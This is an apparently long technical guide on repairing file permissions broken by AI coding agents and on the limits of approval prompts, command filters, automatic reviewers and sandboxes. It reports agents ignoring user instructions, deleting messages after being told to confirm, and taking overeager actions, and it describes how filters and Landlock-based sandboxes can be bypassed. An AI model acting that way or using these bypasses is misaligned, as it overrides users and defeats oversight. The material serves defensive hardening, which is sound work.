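Running the restore on `C:\Users\Ana` would make Windows look for `C:\Users\Ana\Ana`. The command above changes only the files named in the list, not the other profiles in `C:\Users`. If Ana has a new account because she reinstalled Windows, `/substitute` can replace her old SID with the new one during the restore.

Someone without a saved list of permissions may be able to make one from a backup. std.rocks' *Restoring security descriptors from a backup with Icacls command* describes an administrator who accidentally reset the permissions on a shared folder. They attached an earlier Windows snapshot as a drive, saved its ACLs with `icacls` and applied them to the current files. This restores the permissions without reverting the documents to older versions. On Linux, the same method works with `getfacl` and `setfacl`.

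A backup can restore permissions only if it kept them. Copies on a USB stick formatted as FAT or exFAT don't keep them, and many cloud storage services don't either. macOS doesn't include `getfacl` or `setfacl`, but Time Machine, its built-in backup program, preserves permissions.

Without a list or a backup, a user can run `icacls /reset`, which replaces each file's ACL with the default entries inherited from the parent folder. This discards any entries that someone set for that file on purpose. If the parent still has a bad entry, the reset copies that too.

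A reset is especially risky on the profile folder. Windows normally protects `C:\Users\Ana` by giving it its own permission entries instead of those from `C:\Users`, which would let other accounts read it. A reset could remove that protection. NetApp's *ICACLS reset* describes a worse result on one of the company's network shares, where the command removed all the permissions and the owner.

If even an administrator can't open the folder, IBM suggests using `icacls` to grant the Administrators group full control, then `takeown` if that fails. Both commands make further changes, so they're a last resort.

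#### 4. Repair SSH keys

SSH has strict, well-known permission requirements, so the user can repair the permissions on SSH files without a saved list. On Linux and macOS, the `.ssh` folder should have mode 0700 and private keys 0600. Other accounts must not be able to write to the home directory, because an SSH server normally checks this before it accepts a key listed in `authorized_keys`.

On Windows, a Microsoft moderator gives the main commands in a reply to Reprobus R's *Setting Permissions for SSH Key* (2026). For a key called `id_rsa`, they are:

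`icacls "C:\Users\Ana\.ssh\id_rsa" /inheritance:r`

`icacls "C:\Users\Ana\.ssh\id_rsa" /grant:r "Ana:(R)"`

The first removes all inherited entries, and the second lets Ana read the key. The moderator also removes any entries for Authenticated Users, Users and Everyone. If a sandbox account or an unknown SID has its own entry on the file, Ana needs to remove that entry too.

#### 5. Repair system files and programs

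A recursive command run with administrator rights may have damaged system files. Package managers, which install most software on Linux, can restore many of those files' permissions.

On Fedora and Red Hat systems, `rpm -Va` compares installed files with the package database and marks a changed mode with the letter M. `rpm --setugids` restores the recorded owners, and `rpm --setperms` restores the modes. `--setugids` should run first, because changing a file's owner can clear the set-user-ID bit that `sudo` needs. On Debian and Ubuntu, users usually reinstall the affected packages, which unpacks the files again with their original modes.

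Package managers have no record of Ana's documents, and often none of the files that a program created after it was installed. If `sudo` no longer works, she may have to start the repair from recovery mode or a USB installer. Reinstalling the system can then be quicker and more reliable than looking for every damaged file.

#### 6. Restore execute permission from Git

Git records which files in a project should be executable. The recorded mode of an ordinary file is 100755 if it should be executable and 100644 if not. `git ls-files -s` prints the recorded mode of every tracked file.

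Git records whether a file is executable but not whether it is private. It stores both 0600 and 0644 as 100644, and both 0700 and 0755 as 100755. If Git had tracked all 100,000 files in the example, Ana could reset them to 0644 and then restore execute permission where Git recorded it. That would correct 95,000 files but leave the 5,000 private ones readable by other accounts.

She should change the modes with `chmod` rather than `git restore`, which would also discard her unstaged edits. Git doesn't distinguish 0777 from 0755, so a clean `git status` doesn't show that the permissions are safe. If `core.fileMode` is off, Git also ignores changes to execute permission.

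#### 7. Remove leftover entries, then accounts

A sandbox's ACL entries are easier to remove while Windows can still display their names. The user should first uninstall the program or disable its sandbox, because it may otherwise add the entries again.

For an entry on the top folder, the command is:

`icacls C:\Users\Ana /remove:g CodexSandboxOffline`

This removes that account's "allow" entries, including the copies inherited by files lower in the folder tree. `/remove` without `:g` also removes "deny" entries. Searching again with `/findsid` can find entries that a program wrote directly onto individual files. The user then needs to repeat the process for the other sandbox account and for the group that both accounts belong to.

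If the account no longer exists, `icacls` accepts its SID with an asterisk in front, as in `*S-1-5-21-...`. Removing every SID without a name could break a sandbox that still uses one of them.

Files owned by the sandbox accounts need a new owner before the user deletes those accounts. `icacls /setowner` can change the owner, but Essential Books notes that it doesn't force the change. To force it, the user can run `takeown`. The user can then delete the accounts under "Other users" in Settings, as Pureinfotech describes.

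#### 8. Test as an ordinary user

The user should test the repair from a normal terminal, because an administrator's terminal can hide remaining problems. They should log in to a server with SSH, build a project, and start any applications that had failed. They can also check from a second account that private files don't open.

If the user has a list from before the change, they can save a new one in the same way and compare the two. On Linux, `diff before.acl repaired.acl` shows any remaining differences.

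The agent's sandbox needs a separate test because a command can fail there and still work outside it. In *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*, a second Antigravity user describes an "access denied" error involving NUL, the Windows device that discards output. An ordinary command could still write to NUL, so Windows itself was working. Resetting permissions on one Antigravity folder, deleting it and reinstalling the program didn't immediately fix the agent's terminal. The terminal worked again later, after the user had also checked another folder for leftover SIDs.

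### When to replace keys and passwords

Restoring a private key to mode 0600 stops other ordinary accounts from reading it but does not affect copies they may already have made. A copied SSH key still works on each server that accepts it until the key is removed from that server.

The user therefore has to consider who could have read the key while the permissions were wrong:

- On a shared server where untrusted people or programs could reach the file, replace the key.
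- If the key appeared in an agent's output, replace it, because the harness may have sent it to the model's provider and saved it in a log.
- If an untrusted script ran under an account that could read the key, replace it, even if that account existed only for a sandbox.
- On a personal computer with no other users and no untrusted programs running under other accounts, replacement is less urgent.

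Usually no log shows who read a file, because neither Windows nor Linux normally records every read. Access times don't show who opened it either, and many systems update them only occasionally. Without other evidence, it's safer to replace a key that gives access to something important than to assume nobody copied it.

A strong passphrase gives some protection, because someone with a copy of the key still has to guess it. But changing the passphrase afterwards affects only Ana's file, so the stolen copy still opens with the old passphrase.

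To replace an SSH key safely, Ana should create a new key, add its public half to each server and check that she can log in. She can then remove the old public key from every server and service that accepted it. Deleting the old private key from her computer isn't enough. She also needs to replace access tokens and passwords at the services that issued them.

If other accounts could write to the files, Ana should also check the files' contents. Someone could have added a key to `authorized_keys` or a command to her shell's start-up file, and restoring the permissions wouldn't remove either. She should check before creating new keys, since a malicious start-up command could steal those too.

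## Why do approval prompts and command filters miss these changes?

Written instructions, command filters and approval prompts act before a command runs. An instruction works only if the model follows it. A filter compares the command's text with a list of patterns, and a prompt usually shows the same text to a person. The text often doesn't make clear which files will change. These safeguards also cover only what the model proposes, so they didn't apply to the permission changes that Codex's Windows setup made.

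### Written instructions

A user can write "never change permissions outside the build folder" in a request or in a file that the harness adds to the prompt, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`. The model reads this instruction before choosing its next tool call, so it may never propose the bad command. Instructions can also set limits that are hard to write as a pattern, such as "leave anything that belongs to Ben alone". Stated limits worked well in short tests by Qu and colleagues.

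However, the harness doesn't check commands against these instructions. Anthropic explains that the instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

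Models can lose an instruction in a long session, but they can also ignore one, as happened in 38 of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues. One agent wrote that it gets absorbed in a problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules".

### Command filters

Filter rules determine whether the harness allows a command, refuses it or asks the user for approval. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule written `Bash(chmod *)` makes the harness ask before running a command that starts with `chmod`. Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, so a narrow "allow" rule can't make an exception to a broad "deny" rule.

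Claude Code matches commands fairly carefully. It splits a line with several commands and checks each one. It looks past common wrappers such as `timeout`, and it doesn't treat a command it can't fully parse as read-only. A filter can therefore catch the usual form of a dangerous command, which is often the form a model uses when it makes an honest mistake. The UT Austin lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* call such rules "guardrails against accidents".

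Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards in six harnesses:

| Harness | File tools: writing in the project | File tools: access outside it | Default filter rules | Rules users can add | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | About 150 | Wildcards | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | Command prefixes | On, with fallback |
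| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | Wildcards | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse | 75 | Regular expressions | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | Wildcards, "allow" only | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse | 122 | Regular expressions, no "ask" | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside the sandbox. The two columns about file tools don't apply to `chmod`, which runs in the shell, so the types of filter rules available matter more. In the versions compared, Cursor users couldn't write a rule to block `chmod`, and Copilot users couldn't write one that made the harness ask before running it.

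Claude Code and Codex have since changed how they handle approvals. Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode. In April 2026, OpenAI added a similar option to Codex called auto review, which users have to select.

Some defaults are stricter about permission changes than about deletions. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode runs `rm`, `mv` and `cp` inside the project without asking, but not `chmod`. For the most important folders, however, deletions are restricted more tightly. According to Anthropic, an "allow" rule can't approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical path, but this protection doesn't cover `chmod`.

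#### Why matching text isn't enough

A rule for `chmod` doesn't catch programs that change a file's mode by calling the operating system directly, as installers and build tools routinely do. Nobody could list every program that might change a permission. Anthropic warns that a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

The same command can also have different effects. The effect of `chmod -R 777 "$BUILD_DIR/"` depends on the variable's value, and the effect of `./fix-build.sh` depends on the script's contents, but the filter receives the same text each time.

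Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked a command's text instead of its effect. In another 77, the shell provided a way around a restriction on the built-in file tools. A harness that refused every script it didn't recognise would block ordinary builds, so most harnesses ask the user instead.

### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt can help a user catch a command that no rule covers. If Ana asked for a spelling correction and the agent proposes `chmod -R 777 ~`, she can see that something is wrong, but only if she understands the command.

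Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a two-line file one folder above the project. To change that one word, Codex asked for approval of a shell script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message in case it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for the result.

The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the script that edits the file. That option isn't limited to a particular file or word, so a user who wants to approve one small edit could also be approving later edits to other files, such as the shell's start-up file. A rule for the exact script would be too narrow, because the next edit would probably involve a different word or file and wouldn't match.

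Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line, whereas prompts for file edits may show the text before and after. A user may therefore see a clear preview of a one-line edit but only a short command when an agent is about to change the permissions of 40,000 files.

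According to Anthropic, Claude Code now offers "don't ask again" only when the approval prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. If a user chooses this option for `npm test`, the prompt shows the rule as `npm test *`, and the rule applies to later sessions in the same repository. The user still has to recognise that `npm test` runs code that the project can change.

#### How broad saved rules become

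The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these, 22.2% allowed `rm` with any arguments, 14.5% allowed any Python script, and only 1.1% contained a "deny" rule. Developers normally keep these files out of public repositories, so the sample may over-represent less careful developers.

Data from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the habit is common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an "allow" rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or Node. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had a rule that let Codex start another copy of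 itself in full access mode.

A broad "allow" rule can disable a stricter rule in practice. If Ana makes Claude Code ask about `chmod` but allows every Python script, a script can change permissions without a prompt. Claude Code sets such rules aside in auto mode for this reason, but they apply again when the user switches back to manual approval.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

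In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own computers or projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in a result that favoured auto mode. Still, even the early rate is low, which suggests that fatigue made an existing problem worse.

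Yan found people much better at refusing unwanted actions. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants asked to approve each action individually blocked slightly more of those seven than an automatic reviewer did. But with only 18 actions to review, more than a third of them unwanted, participants had more reason to stay alert than someone approving their hundredth build command.

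Reducing the number of prompts didn't help by itself. Another group in the study set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 per person to about 11, but the rate at which this group blocked unwanted actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved everything individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had approved 133 at a prompt.

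Computer simulations point to a similar problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less attentive with each request, and finds that asking for approval of every action is less safe than asking about a smaller selection. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), the best policy depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, and fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. Neither result is based on observing real people, so harness developers can't use them to determine how many prompts are too many.

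### Automatic reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both introduced a second model that can answer approval requests in place of the user. The two systems differ in what they review and how much they see:

| | Codex auto review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Requests to cross the sandbox's limits | Most shell commands, and file changes outside the project |
| What it doesn't review | Anything the sandbox already allows | Ordinary file reads and edits inside the project |
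| What it sees | The user's messages, the agent's updates, relevant tool calls and results, and the request | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
| After repeated refusals | Ends the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

When either reviewer refuses a command, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex agent must not use a workaround to get the same result. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

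Codex's reviewer can't stop a permission change that the sandbox allows, such as one inside a writable project folder. It also has nothing to review in full access mode, because Codex never asks for approval there. OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 deletions happened most often in full access mode.

Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from what its reviewer sees so that the agent can't argue for a bad command, and it removes tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without tool results, the reviewer has more trouble judging existing scripts. If `fix-build.sh` was already in Ana's project, its contents would appear only in a tool result, so the reviewer might see only its name. The reviewer could examine the code if the agent wrote the script during the session.

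#### Published error rates

Anthropic filters commands in two stages to limit unnecessary refusals. The first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about the commands that the first flagged. Adding the second stage reduced the share of ordinary commands blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The published results vary widely with the test:

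| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex auto review | Invented overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex auto review | Invented prompt-injection attacks | 0.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Commands from the study of paid testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

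The first five results come from the companies that make the reviewers. The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions. Codex's 0.7% miss rate covers attacks that run remote code or send data out. The rate rises to 9.8% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues argue that most of the additional missed actions weren't serious enough to block.

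The 81% figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an early version of auto mode. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, many of the misses were file edits that never reached the reviewer. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous. The figure is therefore better evidence of what auto mode leaves unreviewed than of how often it misjudges a command like `chmod -R 777 ~`.

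Anthropic found that when the reviewer let an overeager action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's shared history. A reviewer could similarly take "fix the access errors" as permission to open up access to a whole home directory.

Both companies tell their reviewers to block actions that weaken security, and a broad permission change could be one of them. OpenAI's test of overeager actions covers this category, but the company doesn't report a separate score for it. Neither company has published an error rate for file permissions.

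These systems can still remove many prompts. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped for the user after the other three, compared with 720 interruptions under manual approval.

### When prompts work

Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about how to do the work rather than safety. But plans appear less often than permission requests and describe what will happen in ordinary language, so users have more reason to read them.

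Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more informative prompts help. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. In one case, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file that it had built from the full invoices. Each participant saw one of four kinds of prompt:

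| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants approved fewer harmful requests as the prompts became more informative, but the study was small and the difference between the final two prompts could be due to chance. Participants also knew their task was to judge requests, and half of those requests were harmful. A developer might not read the same prompt as carefully during a normal day's work.

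The better prompts also take longer. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take almost two hours, so a harness needs to save them for actions that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking, but always need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory. The same rule would suit permission changes.

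#### A useful prompt for a permission change

Suppose Ana's agent proposes `chmod -R 777 "$BUILD_DIR/"`, the variable is empty, and her home directory contains the 100,000 files from the earlier repair example. A conventional prompt would show only the command. A more useful one would show this:

| Information | What Ana sees |
|---|---|
| Her request | "Let the build write to its output folder" |
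| Actual path | `/`, because `BUILD_DIR` is empty |
| Number of files | 100,000 in `/home/ana`; most system files will refuse the change |
| Old rights | Only Ana can change any of them; 5,000 are completely private |
| New rights | Every account can read, change and run all 100,000 |
| Can she undo it? | No, because there is no saved list of the old modes |

Ana could see at once that the command goes far beyond her request. The prompt could offer to cancel, to change only the build folder, or to save the old modes first. It shouldn't offer "don't ask again", because the same command could have a different target next time.

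To produce these details, the harness would have to work out the variable's value in the shell that will run the command, then count the files and read their modes. If the target changed before Ana answered, the harness would need to check again. Hossain and colleagues recommend this second check so that the action that runs is the one the person approved.

A setup program such as Codex's could use the same format for the accounts and permission entries it adds.

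A harness can't produce this preview for every command, because it may be unable to determine what an unfamiliar script will do until the script runs. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns a separate "unknown" result when evidence is missing, and a permission prompt could do the same. For `./fix-build.sh`, it should show Ana that the number of files affected and their new permissions are unknown, so that she doesn't mistake a missing warning for a sign that the script is safe.

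## What can sandboxes and narrower permissions prevent?

A sandbox limits a command while it runs, so it works even if nobody understood the command beforehand. If `BUILD_DIR` is empty, `chmod -R 777 "$BUILD_DIR/"` becomes `chmod -R 777 /`, but the operating system still allows or blocks the change for each file. How much this helps depends on where the agent runs and whether the sandbox restricts permission changes as well as writes. On Linux, one sandboxing method that coding agents have used restricts writes but not permission changes.

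### Where an agent can run

Suppose Ana's project is in `/home/ana/app` and an agent runs `chmod -R 777 /` without administrator rights:

| Where the agent runs | What the command could change | What the arrangement costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own account | Everything she owns | Nothing |
| A separate account | Files that the separate account owns | A shared folder, plus separate tools and logins |
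| An operating-system sandbox | The project and other writable folders, or everything Ana owns if the sandbox uses only Landlock | Little setup, but some commands fail |
| A container | Files inside the container and in any writable host folder | An image to build and maintain |
| A virtual machine | Files inside the machine and in any writable shared folder | The most setup, memory and disk space |

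#### A separate account

On Linux, write access to a file doesn't include the right to change its mode. An agent running under its own account could therefore rewrite or delete files that Ana shares with it, but couldn't change their modes. Windows is less strict, because an entry that gives an account full control also lets it change permissions.

If `/home/ana` has mode 0700, the agent's account can't reach the project in `/home/ana/app`. Opening the home directory would expose other files, so Ana could move the project to `/srv/app` and give a shared group write access. The agent would also need its own development tools and Git login.

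Files that the agent creates belong to its account, so Ana can't change their modes without administrator rights. The agent also becomes the owner of any existing file it edits with a tool that saves by replacing the file, such as `sed -i`.

The account shouldn't be able to use `sudo`. It shouldn't belong to the `docker` group either, because a member of that group can start a container with the whole disk mounted inside it.

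#### Containers and virtual machines

A container shares the host's kernel but has its own view of the file system, made up of the files from its image and any host folders that the user mounts. If Ana mounts her project as writable on Linux, a `chmod` in the container changes the permissions of the real files. If she mounts her whole home directory this way, the container protects none of it.

In Docker's default setup on Linux, root inside the container has root's power over mounted files, so it can change the modes of project files that Ben owns. Running the agent as an ordinary user in the container avoids this.

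A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it protects better against an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw. For a mistaken `chmod`, the shared folders matter more. Docker's sandbox product lets users mount extra folders read-only, leave out the project folder, or have the agent work on a clone of the repository. With a clone, Ana fetches the agent's commits through Git, and the only file permission Git carries over is the executable setting. Her existing files keep their modes unless she accepts a commit that changes that setting.

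Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as minimal or low for Claude Code's built-in sandbox, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine. A cloud session needs no local setup but requires a Claude subscription and usually a connected GitHub account.

### Why a read-only mount blocks permission changes

Bubblewrap is a Linux program that gives a command its own view of the file system. Codex uses it to mount the whole file system read-only and then mount the project on top as writable. Claude Code's Linux sandbox also uses bubblewrap.

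Before changing a file's mode, the kernel checks whether the file's mount accepts changes. If the mount is read-only, `chmod` fails with "Read-only file system", according to Linux man-pages. The same check stops `chown` and changes to extended attributes, including ACLs. If the sandbox mounts Ana's private key read-only, a sandboxed command running under her account can't change the key's mode, even though she owns it.

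A read-only mount only blocks changes made through that mount, so a file inside it can still be changed through a second name in a writable folder. Some package managers, such as pnpm, save space by giving a stored file a second name inside the project, called a hard link. Both names refer to one file with one mode, so a recursive `chmod` in the project can change the shared copy that Ana's other projects use, even though the folder holding it is read-only.

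### Why Landlock doesn't block them

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up some of its own access. The kernel then applies the limits to that process and every process it starts. A policy can restrict actions such as reading, writing, creating, renaming and deleting files. But it can't currently restrict `chmod`, `chown` or `setxattr`, the call that sets extended attributes, according to the kernel's documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026). Salaün expects future versions to add these restrictions.

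The gap exists because changing a mode doesn't involve opening the file for writing. Suppose a policy lets a command read everything in Ana's home directory but write nothing there:

| Action on Ana's letter | Landlock alone | Read-only mount |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete the file | Blocked | Blocked |
| Change its mode with `chmod` | Allowed | Blocked |
| Give it to another of Ana's groups with `chgrp` | Allowed | Blocked |
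| Add a user to its ACL with `setfacl` | Allowed | Blocked |

A recursive `chmod` also has to list the contents of each folder, and Landlock can block that listing. If the policy denied reading the home directory, `chmod -R 777 ~` would change the top folder's mode and then fail to list its contents. But many agent sandboxes let commands read most of the disk, in which case the command could change the mode of everything Ana owns.

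Landlock does protect against `sudo`. Before an ordinary process can use Landlock, it must set a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops set-user-ID programs such as `sudo` from giving it more rights. The newest version can also forbid individual capabilities, including CAP_FOWNER. That would stop a root process from changing permissions on other people's files, but Ana doesn't need a capability to change permissions on her own.

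This gap affected Codex. In January 2026, a developer removed a step that used read-only mounts, so the file limits in Codex's Linux sandbox again relied "solely on Landlock", according to *codex-linux-sandbox* (viyatb-oai, 2026). OpenAI moved the sandbox to bubblewrap in Codex 0.115. Before then, the sandbox would have stopped `rm -rf ~` but probably not `chmod -R 777 ~`. This is an inference from the kernel documentation, not a reported incident.

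Codex can still fall back to Landlock where bubblewrap doesn't work, for example on some restricted container hosts. Cursor also relied on Landlock in the version that Zhong and colleagues examined.

### Seatbelt on macOS, and a test for any sandbox

Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. The harness gives Seatbelt a list of allowed operations, and the kernel enforces the list. Neither company states in its sandbox documentation whether the write limits cover `chmod`. They probably do, because Seatbelt's rule language treats changes to a file's mode, owner and ACL as kinds of write.

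Ana can check on her own machine. In an ordinary terminal, she creates an empty file outside the project:

`touch ~/perm-test`

She then asks the agent to run `chmod 700 ~/perm-test` inside the sandbox and declines any offer to run it outside. If `ls -l ~/perm-test` still shows no execute permission, the sandbox blocked the change. The test also works on Linux, where it can reveal a sandbox that relies on Landlock alone.

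### A Codex permission profile

This profile lets Codex write to the project but hides most of the disk. It belongs in `~/.codex/config.toml`:

```toml
default_permissions = "app-only"
approval_policy = "never"

[permissions.app-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.app-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "deny"
":slash_tmp" = "deny"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.app-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
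"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

It starts from the built-in `:workspace` profile, which makes the project writable but keeps its `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only. The `:root` rule then denies access to the rest of the disk, and `:minimal` allows reading the files that common tools need. The last line hides files such as `.env` that often hold passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for these files before the sandbox starts. The depth setting limits how deep Codex searches, so a secret in a deeper folder needs its own rule.

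With the approval policy `never`, Codex can't request approval to leave the sandbox, so it has to find another way to finish the task. Commands have no network access unless the profile enables it.

A leftover `sandbox_mode` setting can disable these protections. OpenAI says that if the setting appears in any configuration file Codex loads, Codex uses the older sandbox settings and ignores the profile.

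### A Claude Code configuration

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. These settings, saved in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, turn it on:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws", "./.env"],
      "denyWrite": ["./.env"]
    }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
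      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(./.env)",
      "Bash(sudo *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but they can read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys. The `denyRead` list stops them from reading the secrets named here. According to the University of Vermont's guidance, the list applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to Claude Code's built-in Read tool, so the same secrets are also listed under `permissions`.

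Two of the settings keep Claude Code from falling back to running commands outside the sandbox. Without `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start. Without `"allowUnsandboxedCommands": false`, Claude may retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The retry normally needs the user's approval, but nobody would see that request in a mode that skips prompts.

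This sandbox doesn't run on native Windows. Users there need WSL2 (Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows), a container or a virtual machine.

### What happens to a `chmod`

Suppose Ana uses either configuration on Linux with bubblewrap:

| Command | Without a sandbox | With either configuration |
|---|---|---|
| `chmod -R 777 ~/app/build` | Changes the build folder | Changes the build folder |
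| `chmod 644 ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Exposes the key | Blocked |
| `chmod -R 777 ~` | Changes the whole home directory | Changes the project but not Ana's other files |
| `chmod 777 /etc` | Refused, because root owns the folder | Blocked |
| `sudo chmod -R 777 /etc` | Changes system files if `sudo` doesn't need a password | Blocked, because `sudo` can't gain root's rights |

In the third row, the command can fail on Ana's documents and keys but still make every writable file in her project mode 777, because a recursive `chmod` continues after an error and the project is inside her home directory. Keeping the project outside the home directory would avoid this.

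On a machine without bubblewrap, Codex can run the older `workspace-write` setting under Landlock, which doesn't restrict `chmod`. Codex rejects profiles that Landlock can't enforce, so the profile above would probably stop working there rather than run with weaker protection.

### What remains exposed inside the boundary

An agent that can write to a project can also damage it by mistake. Most of the harm in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied was inside the project. At best, limiting writes to the project could have prevented the 29% that affected system files or the user's other files, and limiting reads and network access could have prevented many of the leaks of secrets.

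That share understates the benefit somewhat. Project files are more likely than family photos or SSH keys to have a copy in Git.

File system limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic notes that an agent with network access could send out any SSH key it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file system access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The agent can also leave code in the project that later runs outside the sandbox. If it adds `chmod -R 777 "$HOME"` to `fix-build.sh` and Ana runs the script from her own terminal, the command runs with all her usual rights. OpenAI therefore advises users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package hooks as sensitive.

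Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover its built-in file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). Running `srt claude` puts all of Claude Code inside one boundary using Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that is still a research preview. If its usual settings file is missing, the runtime starts anyway with built-in limits, so users can't tell from a successful start whether it loaded their rules.

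The sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts for commands inside the project, because Claude Code's auto-allow mode runs sandboxed commands without asking. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, "ask" rules apply only to commands that fall back to the regular approval process, so an "ask" rule for `chmod` won't interrupt a sandboxed `chmod` command, but a "deny" rule will still block it.

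### When legitimate work fails

Development tools use parts of the computer outside the project folder. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox either blocked too much or left accessible files unprotected. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors.

The errors often hide the cause. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a catalogue of such failures, gives these examples:

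| Task | Misleading error | Actual cause | Narrow fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a Git commit with an SSH key | "No such file or directory" | The sandbox blocks reading `~/.ssh` | Allow only the public key file |
| Start a local test server | "Operation not permitted" | The sandbox blocks programs from listening on a port | Allow local binding for that project |
| Connect to a local test server | "Permission denied" | The network rules don't include the local machine | Allow `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` |

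Ana's Claude Code configuration would cause the first problem, since it denies all of `~/.ssh`. The public key isn't secret, so she could allow that one file.

Some tasks that a sandbox blocks can't be allowed without allowing much more. On Linux, recent versions of Claude Code block Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate, so Claude Code can't sign a commit through an SSH agent, the program that holds a user's unlocked keys. The only setting that lifts the block opens every socket the sandbox can see. If one of those sockets controls Docker, a command could start a container with access to the rest of the disk. Signing the commit from an ordinary terminal is safer.

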